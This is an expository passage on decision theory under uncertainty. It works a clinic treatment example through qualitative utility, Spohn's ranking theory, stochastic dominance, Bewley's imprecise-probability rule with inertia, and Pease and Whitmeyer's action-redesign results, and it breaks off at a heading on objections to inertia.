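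Continuity gives the common scale a meaning. If a slow recovery has utility 0.7, it is as good as a lottery in which a full recovery has plausibility 1 and a serious complication has plausibility 0.3. The clinic can try to judge what plausibility of a complication would make the two equally good, but this is no easier than answering the question about probabilities that qualitative methods were meant to avoid.

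The optimistic axioms reverse uncertainty aversion and make the worst outcome fully plausible in the continuity axiom. Under the pessimistic version of the uncertainty axiom, a person is indifferent between a guaranteed complication and a lottery in which a complication and a full recovery are both fully plausible. Under the optimistic version, she is indifferent between that lottery and a guaranteed full recovery. Giang and Shenoy consider both attitudes unreasonable and think a theory of utility should not require someone to declare herself an optimist or a pessimist before she can use it.

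They replace the uncertainty axiom with a direct ranking of lotteries between the best and worst outcomes. Each such lottery is a pair ⟨α, β⟩, where α is the plausibility of the best outcome, β is the plausibility of the worst, and at least one of them is 1. The ranking runs from ⟨1, 0⟩ at the top, through ⟨1, 1⟩ in the middle, to ⟨0, 1⟩ at the bottom. An outcome's utility is the pair that is exactly as good as that outcome. To score a lottery over any outcomes, each number in an outcome's pair is capped at that outcome's plausibility. The score is the pair formed by the largest first number and the largest second number across the outcomes.

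Giang and Shenoy prove that their theory reduces to the pessimistic theory when every outcome is as good as some pair ⟨1, β⟩, and to the optimistic theory when every outcome is as good as some pair ⟨α, 1⟩. Their theory also allows outcomes of both kinds. Caution therefore depends on how someone values outcomes, as it does in expected utility.

The change does not break the clinic's ties. If a slow recovery is worth ⟨1, 0.3⟩, lasting symptoms are worth ⟨0.4, 1⟩, and λ is again 0.5, all four treatments score ⟨1, 0.5⟩. In *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, Weng (2005) responds to such coarseness by redefining possibilistic lotteries to get a version that makes more distinctions.

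### Breaking the ties

Leximin refines maximin. If the worst outcomes of two acts tie, it compares their second-worst outcomes, and so on. From worst to best, the outcomes are (C, B, B) for the baseline b, (C, B, A) for f and k, and (D, A, A) for g. Leximin therefore ranks f and k first, then b, then g. It always ranks an act above any act it dominates, because improving an outcome improves the sorted list. Leximax compares the best outcomes first, so it ranks g first, then f and k, then b.

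Extending this to possibilistic utility takes one more step, because taking the maximum within each state can also hide differences between outcomes. With λ = 0.5, lasting symptoms and a serious complication in s3 both contribute max(0.5, ·) = 0.5 to the score. To keep the difference, we record both 1 − π(s) and the utility for each state, with the larger number first. We compare two such pairs by their first numbers, and by their second numbers if the first ones tie. We then sort each act's three pairs from worst to best and compare acts as leximin does.

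| Act | Worst pair | Middle pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| f | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| k | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| g | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |

All four treatments tied before. Now f and k beat b on the middle pair, and b beats g on the worst pair.

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, show that refinements of this kind are equivalent to expected utilities. The later journal version describes the fault in the original rules as a failure of strict Pareto dominance, another name for state-by-state dominance. The refined rules are numerical, but a decision maker can apply them using only minimum, maximum and scale reversal.

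For the clinic with λ = 0.5, one suitable set of numbers is probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001 for the three variants, and utilities of 1, 0.9999999, 0.9 and 0 for the four outcomes. Expected utility with these numbers ranks all 64 acts exactly as the refined rule does. This explains why the refined rule is transitive and satisfies dominance and the sure-thing principle.

The numbers have to be extreme so that several small losses never add up to more than one larger loss. A clinic whose doctors think the real probabilities are close to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has little reason to accept such extreme numbers. The refinement also still requires the common scale. It ranks f above b for every λ from 0.2 to 0.8, but it ranks g above b at λ = 0.2 and below b at 0.5 and 0.8.

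### Decisions based on ranks

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory measures disbelief with whole numbers. A rank of 0 means no disbelief, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one state has rank 0, and an event has the rank of its least disbelieved state. You can read ranks as rough orders of magnitude of probability. In base 10, a probability between 0.1 and 1 gets rank 0, and one between 0.01 and 0.1 gets rank 1.

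Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (first presented in 2000), build a decision theory on these ranks. They adapt the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility, and their approach to possibility theory grew out of this one. The utility of an outcome is a pair of ranks (x, y), which says how firmly you would have to disbelieve in the best and the worst outcome, in a lottery between those two, for the lottery to be equally good. At least one of x and y is 0. If outcome i has rank δᵢ, the utility of the lottery is

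U = min over i of (δᵢ + U(i)),

taking the minimum separately for each number in the pair. Addition takes the place of multiplication in expected utility, and the minimum takes the place of the sum. Giang and Shenoy prove that any preferences that meet their six axioms have exactly one utility function of this form.

Giang and Shenoy give the example of a homeowner in an earthquake zone who believes that an earthquake of intensity 4 will occur, on a scale from 0 to 12. She regards damage up to intensity 2 as acceptable and damage from intensity 4 upwards as unacceptable. Their calculation rates her prospect at (1, 0), slightly on the unacceptable side, and they conclude that she should build a house that can survive intensity 4. Maximin would have her plan for intensity 12. The calculation does not compare house designs and their costs, which a real choice of house would also require.

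In the clinic, let s1 have rank 0 and let s2 and s3 have rank r. Let a slow recovery be worth (0, 3) and lasting symptoms (0, 1). The first number is then 0 for all four treatments. The second, where higher is better, is r + 1 for f and k, r for g, and the smaller of 3 and r + 1 for b. Because ranks add, g always comes below f, whereas the unrefined possibilistic rule often fails to separate them. But f still ties with b unless r is at least 3. Fargier and Sabbadin find the same inefficiency in order-of-magnitude expected utility in general. The theory also requires the clinic to add degrees of disbelief, which an ordering of plausibility alone does not allow.

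*Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (Spohn, 2017) tests the theory on an academic with a secure job who is offered a more exciting post without tenure. Suppose she values her present job as much as a lottery between tenure in the new post and unemployment, where she has no belief about which she will get. Then she should accept the offer if she believes she will get tenure. If her employer responds with a chance of promotion, she should accept the new post only if her confidence in getting tenure there exceeds the smaller of her confidence in the promotion and the promotion's utility. Expected utility theory would multiply likelihood by value instead, so greater confidence in the promotion would always count in favor of staying. Spohn finds the advice plausible in this case but grants that it may look quite implausible in others.

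He is more critical of the field as a whole. He says that researchers have proved many representation theorems for non-probabilistic decision theories, but have seldom argued about which axioms a rational person should accept or applied the theories to anything as complex as the problems in a textbook on statistical decision theory. He also sees no clear way to extend the theories to game theory.

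In *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic* (2025), Spohn still regards Giang and Shenoy's theory as the only proposal for basing decisions on ranks. He modifies it to connect it with conditional deontic logic, which studies what someone ought to do if certain conditions hold, and hopes the result will be useful in legal theory.

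## Stochastic dominance with ranked outcomes

Under Fargier and Perny's fixed-reference rule, treatment g ranked below the clinic's baseline b when the reference was lasting symptoms, and above it when the reference was a full recovery. The clinic can avoid choosing one reference by using every outcome on its list as a reference. A replacement then has to do at least as well as the baseline against each of them.

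With probabilities, this test is first-order stochastic dominance. Act f stochastically dominates act g if, for every outcome x,

p(f ≥ x) ≥ p(g ≥ x),

and the inequality is strict for at least one x. Here p(f ≥ x) is the probability that f gives x or something better. The definition uses the ranking of outcomes and no utilities. (Economists also use a second-order version, which assumes aversion to risk and so needs to know how large gains and losses are.)

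For the clinic, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the chances are as follows.

| Act | A | B or better | C or better | D or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = (B,B,C) | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| f = (A,B,C) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| k = (A,C,B) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| g = (A,A,D) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both f and k dominate b. Treatment k is worse than b in s2, but this is offset because k is better by the same step in s3, which is equally likely. It is also better in s1. Treatment g does not dominate b, because it adds a 25% chance of a serious complication. Since b does not dominate g either, the test leaves them unranked.

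Making s3 rarer would not make g dominant unless the clinic could rule s3 out. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) gives the simplest case of this, in which a random payoff with any chance of falling below a fixed benchmark cannot dominate that benchmark.

### Every utility function that fits the ranking

Act f has at least as high an expected utility as act g under every utility function that respects the ranking if and only if, for each level, f is at least as likely as g to give an outcome at that level or higher. Müller and Wiesel trace this equivalence to Hadar and Russell in 1969.

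For the proof, number the outcomes from x₁, the worst, to xₘ, the best. The utility of an outcome is u(x₁) plus all the steps in utility up to that outcome. The step from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ counts whenever the act gives xᵢ or better, so

expected utility of f = u(x₁) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] · p(f ≥ xᵢ), summing over i from 2 to m.

1. If u respects the ranking, no step is negative. So if f is at least as likely as g to reach every level, its expected utility is at least as high.
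2. Suppose instead that f is less likely than g to reach some level xᵢ. Let u be 1 for xᵢ and everything better, and 0 for everything worse. Each act's expected utility is then its chance of reaching xᵢ, so g's is higher. Adding a tiny amount of utility for each rank makes u strictly increasing without changing this result.

With the clinic's utilities, the formula gives 0.625 for b, 0.775 for f and k, and 0.75 for g. The values for f and k are higher than b's under any utilities that rank a full recovery above a slow one. Whether g's value is higher than b's depends on the utilities, so stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two.

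The principle does not depend on expected utility. Sarin and Wakker (2000), in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, study agents who judge acts by the probabilities of their outcomes and respect stochastic dominance, but need not maximize expected utility. Such an agent could give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Stochastic dominance can also rank some options that expected value cannot distinguish. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory, discusses two options that each offer some chance of an infinite payoff and no chance of an infinite loss. Their expected values are equal even if one offers a far greater chance of the infinite payoff. If the only other possible outcome is getting nothing, the option with the greater chance stochastically dominates the other.

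### Likelihood without numbers

Fargier and Perny suggest a version that needs only a comparative likelihood order:

f is at least as good as g if and only if [f ≥ x] ≿_L [g ≥ x] for every outcome x.

To compare k with b, the clinic goes down its list of outcomes:

| Level | k reaches it in | b reaches it in |
|---|---|---|
| A | s1 | no state |
| B or better | s1, s3 | s1, s2 |
| C or better | every state | every state |

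The doctors think s2 and s3 are equally likely, so by additivity the two events in the middle row are also equally likely. That is enough to rank k above b. As with likely dominance, a ranking of single states is not enough for some other comparisons.

Fargier and Perny also give a reversed version, which compares how likely each act is to do no better than x. The two versions agree when likelihood is additive, because doing no better than x means failing to reach the next outcome up. They can disagree when likelihood is a possibility ordering. Suppose s1 is the most plausible variant. Then "s1 or s2", the event in which g avoids a complication, is as plausible as the set of all states, and the first version ranks g above b. The reversed version does not, because a complication is possible under g and impossible under b.

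Sarin and Wakker use the same comparison as an axiom, which they call cumulative dominance. If f is at least as likely as g to reach each level, f must be at least as good as g, and strictly better if it is more likely to reach some level. They derive likelihood from bets, as Savage did. In their theory, cumulative dominance constrains preferences, which can still be complete. Fargier and Perny's rule instead uses it to determine every preference, so two acts remain unranked if neither dominates the other.

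Their main result assumes Savage's P1, P3, P5 and P6. Given these, an agent's preferences satisfy cumulative dominance and the sure-thing principle for bets exactly when she has a probability function, judges acts only by the chances of their outcomes, and respects stochastic dominance. Only the chances matter because, if two acts give every outcome the same chance, cumulative dominance applies in both directions, so each act must be at least as good as the other.

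One could object that the axiom is very close to the conclusion. Sarin and Wakker reply that axioms should be easy to understand and to test against people's choices, no matter how short the proof is. Their earlier paper, *A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility* (1992), used cumulative dominance for agents whose probabilities need not be additive, and derived ordinary expected utility from a modified form of cumulative dominance.

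### Pairing the outcomes

Stochastic dominance can also be described by pairing outcomes. An act f is at least as likely as g to reach each level exactly when we can pair f's outcomes with g's, preserving each act's probabilities, so that f's outcome is never worse than the outcome of g it is paired with. This follows from a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965.

One way to find such a pairing is to line up each act's outcomes from worst to best, giving each a length equal to its probability, and pair whatever falls at the same point. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) presents this method under the name quantile coupling. For k and b it gives:

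| Share of the probability | Outcome of k | Outcome of b |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.25 | C | C |
| Next 0.25 | B | B |
| Best 0.5 | A | B |

No pair has a worse outcome for k than for b. The outcomes of g can't be paired with those of b in this way, because g's complication has to be paired with some outcome of b, and every outcome of b is better than that complication.

The proof is short when the outcomes are fully ranked. If no pair is worse for f, then f reaches every level that g reaches in the same pair, so f is at least as likely as g to reach each level. Conversely, suppose that at some point in the line-up g's outcome is x and f's is worse than x. Then a larger share of f's outcomes than of g's lies below x, so f is less likely to reach x. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) notes that the general theorem, which allows outcomes to be only partly ranked, is not trivial to prove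 even for finitely many outcomes.

State-by-state dominance pairs f(s) with g(s) in each state s. Stochastic dominance allows any pairing that respects the probabilities, including pairings that split a state, which Easwaran's swaps of the clinic's states could not do.

In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell derives the principle from state-by-state dominance and what he calls Stochasticism, the principle that options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. Imagine three tickets for a scooter that depend on a card drawn from a shuffled deck. The first wins on any red card, the second on a diamond and the third on a club. The first ticket dominates the second state by state. It does not dominate the third, which wins on a club when the first loses. But the second and third tickets both have a one-in-four chance of winning, so they are equally good by Stochasticism.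 The first ticket is therefore better than the third as well.

### Outcomes that are only partly ranked

Checking one outcome at a time can go wrong when some outcomes are incomparable. In an example from Russell, Inga wants good coffee and a quiet place to write. Having both is best and having neither is by far the worst, but she cannot compare having only the coffee with having only the quiet place.

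| Café | Both | Coffee only | Quiet only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

For every outcome in the table, the Percolator is at least as likely as Quixote's to give her something at least as good. For example, each café has a 2/3 chance of giving her something at least as good as "coffee only". The Percolator is also more likely to give her both, so it passes the test. But it has a one-third chance of the worst outcome, which Quixote's never gives her, so she could reasonably prefer Quixote's.

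We can fix this by checking sets of outcomes as well. If a set contains every outcome that is at least as good as some member of it, the better option must be at least as likely to give an outcome in the set. The set "coffee only, quiet only or both" rules out the Percolator as the better option, because the Percolator gives one of these outcomes with probability 2/3 and Quixote's does with probability 1. With finitely many outcomes, an option passes this test exactly when a pairing exists. With infinitely many, Russell shows that the test can fail too, so he defines stochastic dominance by the pairing.

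### A conflict with likely dominance

Suppose three states are equally likely, and number the outcomes so that a higher number is better.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| New act | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The new act has a one-third chance of outcome 4, which the baseline never gives. For each lower outcome, the two acts have the same chance of giving that outcome or a better one, so the new act stochastically dominates the baseline. But the baseline gives a better outcome in two of the three states, so likely dominance ranks it above the new act.

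The conflict can be much more lopsided. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely states, and the baseline gives outcome 100 in the first, 99 in the second, and so on down to 1. The new act gives an outcome one rank lower in each of the first 99 states and outcome 101 in the last. The new act stochastically dominates the baseline, yet it is worse in 99% of states. It could not be worse in every state, because the baseline would then dominate it.

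Such conflicts can arise only when the two acts' outcomes depend on each other through the states. If we drew one outcome of the new act and, independently, one outcome of the baseline from the three-state table, the new act would do better with probability 4/9 and worse with probability 3/9. In general, if one act stochastically dominates another and their outcomes are independent, the dominant act is at least as likely to do better as to do worse.

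### Whether the link between acts should matter

In an example from Francis and Gustafsson, one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but it offers equal chances of $4 and $2, while the second offers equal chances of $3 and $1. They argue that you should care about your chances of getting the money, not which side of the coin brings it.

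Likely dominance itself supplies the steps of an argument against its verdict in the three-state case:

1. It ranks (3,2,1) level with (2,3,1), since each is better in one of two equally likely states.
2. It ranks (2,3,1) level with (2,1,3) for the same reason.
3. It ranks (2,1,4) above (2,1,3), which it dominates state by state.

If preference and indifference are transitive, the new act (2,1,4) is better than the baseline (3,2,1). A clinic that keeps the baseline has to accept all three steps but reject their conclusion.

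People cannot always defer to their better-informed selves, so someone need not favor the baseline just because she would probably prefer it once she learned the actual state. Francis and Gustafsson compare two gambles on a coin flip, one that adds a small bonus to a prize on heads and one that adds it on tails. You know that you will not be indifferent between them after the coin lands, but you should be indifferent now. They also reject the rule of choosing whichever gamble will probably turn out better, because it can be rational to take a 40% chance of a large payoff. In the three-state case, the sizes of the gains and losses cannot justify choosing the baseline either, because every utility function that fits the ranking favors the new act.

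A better reason to consider the states is that the same outcome may matter more in one state than in another. Suppose variant s2 mainly affects children, and the clinic cares more about how quickly children recover. It ranks the four outcomes in the same order for every variant, but it would not swap a slow recovery in s2 for one in s3, as treatment k does. The clinic can fix this by describing the outcomes more fully, distinguishing a child's slow recovery from an adult's. Treatment k may then no longer dominate b.

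Fairness raises a similar issue. If 300 patients are split equally among the three states of the last table, switching from the baseline to the new act leaves 200 one rank worse off and 100 three ranks better off. The 200 may feel they have a complaint, and we can't tell from the chances of each outcome whether they do. The clinic could count "worse than the old treatment would have been" as part of an outcome, but then an outcome's value would depend on what else was available.

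When outcomes are incomparable, some philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, reject Stochasticism. Francis and Gustafsson's main reply concerns choices like the one between two envelopes containing careers in the military (M) and the priesthood (P). Let N be something worse than either career in every respect. They assume that swapping N with a career between equally likely states makes no difference, since one of the two outcomes is plainly better. With three equally likely states:

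1. (M,P,N) is as good as (N,P,M), which swaps M and N.
2. (N,P,M) is as good as (P,N,M), which swaps N and P.
3. (P,N,M) is as good as (P,M,N), which swaps N and M.

By transitivity, (M,P,N) is as good as (P,M,N). The two agree in the third state, so by the sure-thing principle, swapping M and P makes no difference either. The chooser must then prefer the envelope with the extra $100. Opponents can deny the assumption about N, but Francis and Gustafsson argue that this would mean giving up reasoning from chances almost entirely.

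Ignoring the link also has a practical advantage. A trial that gives each patient only one treatment can estimate both sets of chances, but it does not show how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. Russell suggests treating a state as just a pair of facts, one about what would happen under each act. The clinic can check for stochastic dominance without knowing how likely each pair is.

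Stochastic dominance compares the chances of outcomes under each act, so it also avoids the mistake of the student who stayed out the night before an exam. Only going out can give the student both a pass and a free evening, but studying makes passing more likely, so neither option dominates.

### Transitive but incomplete

Suppose f is at least as likely as g to reach each level, and g is at least as likely as h. If the likelihood order is transitive, then f is at least as likely as h to reach each level, so stochastic dominance is transitive too. This holds even without a predominant event, so three equally likely states cause no cycles.

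Stochastic dominance violates ordinal invariance, so Fargier and Perny's theorem does not apply to it. The baseline (3,2,1) is better than (2,1,4) in the first two states and worse in the third, as (4,4,1) is compared with (1,1,4). Ordinal invariance would therefore require the same verdict in both cases, but (2,1,4) dominates (3,2,1), while (4,4,1) dominates (1,1,4). The verdicts differ because stochastic dominance compares outcomes across states, whereas likely dominance compares them only within each state. When likelihood is additive, stochastic dominance still satisfies the sure-thing principle.

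Stochastic dominance doesn't rank every pair of acts. Suppose there are n equally likely states, the two acts' 2n outcomes are all different, and every ranking of those outcomes is equally likely. One act then stochastically dominates the other with probability 2/(n + 1), which is one half for three states, about 18% for ten and just under 10% for twenty. With twenty states, state-by-state dominance ranks only one pair in 524,288.

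Even so, Müller and Wiesel think exact stochastic dominance is often too demanding. If two payoffs follow bell curves with different spreads, neither dominates, because the wider curve has more probability at both extremes. Very small changes in probability can also eliminate dominance. If s2 had probability 0.26 and s3 had 0.24, k would have a 74% chance of at least a slow recovery, compared with 76% for b, so k would no longer dominate b.

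Almost stochastic dominance allows small violations. It pairs the two options' outcomes from worst to best on a numerical scale and requires the new option's total losses, weighted by probability, to be at most a fraction γ of its total gains, weighted the same way. A γ of 0 gives ordinary stochastic dominance, and a γ of 1 compares averages. With the clinic's utilities as the scale, k meets the condition with a γ of only 0.04 after the change in probabilities, while g requires about 0.44 with the original ones. Müller and Wiesel prove that this relation is transitive for each γ, unlike the relations some other measures of near-dominance produce, and that small changes in the probabilities raise the required γ only slightly.

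A clinic with only a ranking cannot calculate γ, but it can work out which probabilities preserve exact dominance. If s1 is possible, f dominates b whatever the probabilities are, and k dominates b exactly when s3 is at least as likely as s2.

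## Agreement across a set of probabilities, and keeping the status quo

Treatment k stochastically dominates the clinic's baseline b only if variant s3 is at least as likely as s2, and the doctors may not know whether it is. We can describe their beliefs with a set of probability distributions, one for each view they consider reasonable. They prefer one treatment to another if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Unlike stochastic dominance, this rule requires numerical utilities, but the doctors no longer have to choose a single probability for each state.

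With the clinic's utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, treatment g gains 0.3 over b in s1 and s2 and loses 0.4 in s3. Its advantage in expected utility is 0.3 − 0.7·p(s3), which is positive when p(s3) is below 3/7. Treatment k gains 0.3 in s1 and s3 and loses 0.3 in s2, so it beats b when p(s2) is below 1/2. Treatment f dominates b, so it beats b whenever s1 has a positive probability.

If s1 is more likely than s2, and s2 and s3 are equally likely, then p(s2) and p(s3) are both below 1/3. All three treatments therefore beat b under every distribution that fits the doctors' original ranking. But suppose the doctors doubt that ranking, and start instead from their estimate of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This table gives the lowest and highest advantage over b as the set grows:

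| Distributions in the set | f | k | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Each probability within 0.1 of the estimate | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.055 to 0.195 |
| Each probability within 0.2 of the estimate | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.015 to 0.265 |
| Each probability at least 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.24 | −0.18 to 0.24 | −0.26 to 0.23 |

The third set includes distributions with p(s3) above 3/7, so the clinic can no longer rank g above b. The fourth set also leaves k and b unranked. The clinic ranks one option above another only if every distribution in the set supports that ranking, so enlarging the set can remove preferences but never add or reverse them. When statisticians estimate the set from data, they can determine its size by choosing a confidence level.

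### Bewley's theorem

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper first circulated in 1986, makes this distinction precise by removing completeness from a standard version of expected utility theory. His first theorem measures outcomes in utility, so that an act is a list of numbers, one for each state. Its main conditions on strict preference are:

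- **Order.** Preference is transitive, and no act is better than itself.
- **Dominance.** An act is better than any act that it dominates state by state.
- **Continuity.** If y is better than x, so is every act close enough to y.
- **Independence.** Mixing two acts with a third, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them.

Two further conditions cover preferences after learning that an event has occurred, and events whose probabilities everyone knows. Bewley proves that, for any preferences that meet the conditions, there is a closed and convex set Π of probability distributions such that

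x ≻ y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π,

where E_π[x] is the expected utility of x under π. (A convex set contains every average of its members, and a closed set contains its limits.) Preferences are complete exactly when Π contains a single distribution.

The proof turns preferences into geometry.

1. By independence, the preference between x and y depends only on the difference x − y in each state. Let K be the set of differences that count as improvements. For g and b the difference is (0.3, 0.3, −0.4), so the clinic prefers g if this list is in K.
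2. Adding two improvements gives an improvement, and so does multiplying one by a positive number. K is therefore a convex cone.
3. A cone of this kind is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the lists for which some weighted sum is positive.
4. By dominance, K contains every list with a positive entry and no negative ones, so none of the weights can be negative. Scaled to add up to 1, they are a probability distribution.

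A second theorem derives the utilities from preferences too. It assumes that the decision maker can compare any two lotteries over outcomes once she knows the state, and that she ranks them the same way in every state. Any incompleteness in her preferences therefore comes from her beliefs. Mira doesn't satisfy this assumption, because she could not compare marbles with matchsticks even when she knew which outcome each option would give.

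In Bewley's theorem, every distribution in Π gives every state a positive probability. Since Π is closed, each state's probability has a positive minimum across Π. A large enough gain in one state therefore always outweighs a small enough loss in another, so the rule is never quite as cautious as state-by-state dominance.

One could also read disagreement among the distributions as indifference. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) contrasts Bewley's rule with "justifiable" preferences, under which f is at least as good as g if it is at least as good under some distribution in the set. Justifiable preferences are complete but not transitive. With the third set in the table, the clinic would be indifferent between g and b, and also between g and a version of b that is 0.01 better in every state. Strict preference is the same as under Bewley's rule, so it remains transitive.

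### Inertia

Bewley's theorem doesn't cover what the clinic should do when it can't rank two treatments. Bewley therefore adds an assumption of inertia, which is that a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative she prefers to it. Safe policy improvement follows the same rule, so the clinic keeps b unless a replacement has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The guarantee of improvement fails if the set leaves out the true distribution. It also covers only expected utility, so an individual patient may still do worse.

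Inertia does not determine which of several acceptable replacements to choose. With the second set in the table, f, k and g all beat b, but no two of them can be ranked against each other. One clinic might replace b with f and another with g, and neither would then have a reason to change again.

Bewley wanted to explain some economic behavior that is puzzling under expected utility theory, which implies that two people who disagree about the probability of an event should be willing to bet on it. Under inertia, they bet only if one person's lowest probability for the event is higher than the other's highest.

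The main alternative for a set of distributions is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. It ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. With the third set, the lowest expected utility is 0.565 for b and 0.55 for g, so a clinic that used maxmin would choose b even if it were already using g. Some theorists use Bewley's rule where it ranks the acts and maxmin where it doesn't. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) uses an example like Daniel Ellsberg's experiments on vague probabilities to show that this combination can lead to inconsistent choices over time when part of the uncertainty is resolved before the rest.

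### Choosing from a larger menu

With more than two options, there are several ways to apply the idea of agreement. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares them with a coin whose probability of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.70. The chooser has six options, with these payoffs in utility:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at p = 0.28 | Expected utility at p = 0.70 |
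|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

No option dominates another state by state, but three rules narrow the menu:

- **Interval dominance** rejects an option if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. It rejects only option 4, which never exceeds 2.30, while option 5 always gives 2.35.
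- **Maximality** rejects an option if some other option has higher expected utility under every distribution, as in Bewley's rule. It also rejects option 6, because option 1 is better whenever p is below 0.75.
- **E-admissibility** keeps only options that are best under at least one distribution. Option 2 is best when p is low, option 3 when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when it is higher. Option 5 is never best, so this rule rejects it as well.

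Option 5 is maximal because no single option beats it for every value of p. Option 2 beats it when p is below about 0.41, and option 3 beats it when p is above 0.35, so there is always a better option. If option 5 were the status quo, inertia would keep it in place, even though everyone would agree that some other option was better.

Randomizing solves this problem. Choosing option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% gives an expected utility of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which beats option 5. Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt that option 5 is optimal. Someone protecting a baseline should therefore consider random mixtures before concluding that nothing beats it. Maximality and E-admissibility agree if mixtures are available or if there are only two options.

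In general, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance, at least after removing options that another option dominates state by state. The rules also differ in how many linear programs they require.

### Comparing ranges

Interval dominance can reject an obvious improvement. With the third set of distributions, f's expected utility can be as low as 0.655 and b's can be as high as 0.685. The ranges overlap, so a clinic using interval dominance would keep b, although f is no worse in any state. The two extremes come from different distributions, one with many cases of s3 and one with few.

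*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2020) gives axioms for a general form of this rule. The paper proves that the rule always ranks an act above another that does worse in every state only if the preferences fit expected utility with a single distribution. It defends the rule as a model of people who know the range of results each option can produce, but not how the results depend on the state. For example, a physician might know how a drug tends to perform without knowing the underlying biology. If the clinic had only separate records for f and b, and could not tell which variants the patients had, comparing the two ranges might be the best it could do.

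Their version also allows different sets of distributions for the new option and the status quo. A cautious clinic could enlarge the set for the new treatment, which lowers that treatment's worst case and makes it harder to adopt. Whenever the rule approves a replacement, some sure outcome is worse than the replacement and better than the status quo, and the clinic can point to this outcome to justify its choice.

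If both sets contain all possible distributions, the rule reduces to what Li (2017) called obvious dominance, which requires the worst outcome of the new option to be better than the best outcome of the old one. The clinic needs only a ranking of outcomes to check this. None of its alternatives passes, because each can lead to lasting symptoms or worse, while b can lead to a slow recovery.

### Redesigning an option without losing its supporters

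In *How to Make an Action Attractive* (earlier circulated as *How to Make an Action Better*), Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) ask instead how a designer can change an action a into a new action â so that everyone who preferred a to a rival b also prefers â to b. The designer knows each action's payoff in each state, but not what people believe or how they feel about risk.

For people who like more money and are averse or neutral to risk, Pease and Whitmeyer prove that â works if and only if it meets two conditions:

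1. In every state where a pays more than b, â also pays more than b.
2. For some fixed λ between 0 and 1, â pays at least λ·a(s) + (1 − λ)·b(s) in every state s.

Suppose a pays $10 in one state and nothing in the other, while b pays $4 in both. An even mixture of a and b pays $7 in the first state and $2 in the second, so it is a suitable â. If someone prefers a to b, then by independence she also prefers a coin flip between a and b to b for certain. Since she doesn't like risk, she likes the average payoff in each state at least as much as the coin flip, so she prefers â to b. The proof that the conditions are necessary constructs a belief and a utility function for which any other change would make things worse.

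If action b is the riskier one, the same method increases the risk of action a. With the roles reversed, a pays $4 in both states. If we change it to pay $7 and $2, everyone who preferred a to the gamble still does.

The result changes if people might enjoy risk. Suppose someone's utility is the square of the payoff, and she thinks the $10 state has a 20% chance. She prefers the original a, with an expected utility of 20, to a sure $4, with a utility of 16, but the mixture gives her an expected utility of only 13. If all increasing utility functions are allowed, the first condition stays the same, but â must now pay at least as much as a in every state, or at least as much as b in every state.

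This second result is purely ordinal, needing only a ranking of outcomes, because it compares payoffs only within each state. The result for risk-averse people does not require their probabilities or exact utility functions, but it does require amounts of money, because a ranking does not define a point 70% of the way from one outcome to another. In the clinic, which has no such amounts, g could safely become (A,A,C), which improves one outcome and worsens none. Anyone who approved replacing b with g would then also have to approve replacing b with (A,A,C), whatever set of distributions they used.

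Pease and Whitmeyer apply their result to payments for people who try to stop smoking. A scheme with a fixed budget that rewards success and penalizes relapse might increase the total number of attempts, but it would discourage some people who would have tried without it. To avoid discouraging anyone, a scheme must not make failure worse. Pease and Whitmeyer also show that when people first choose what information to gather, and there are three or more states, they may choose an action less often after its payoffs have improved.

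### Objections to inertia

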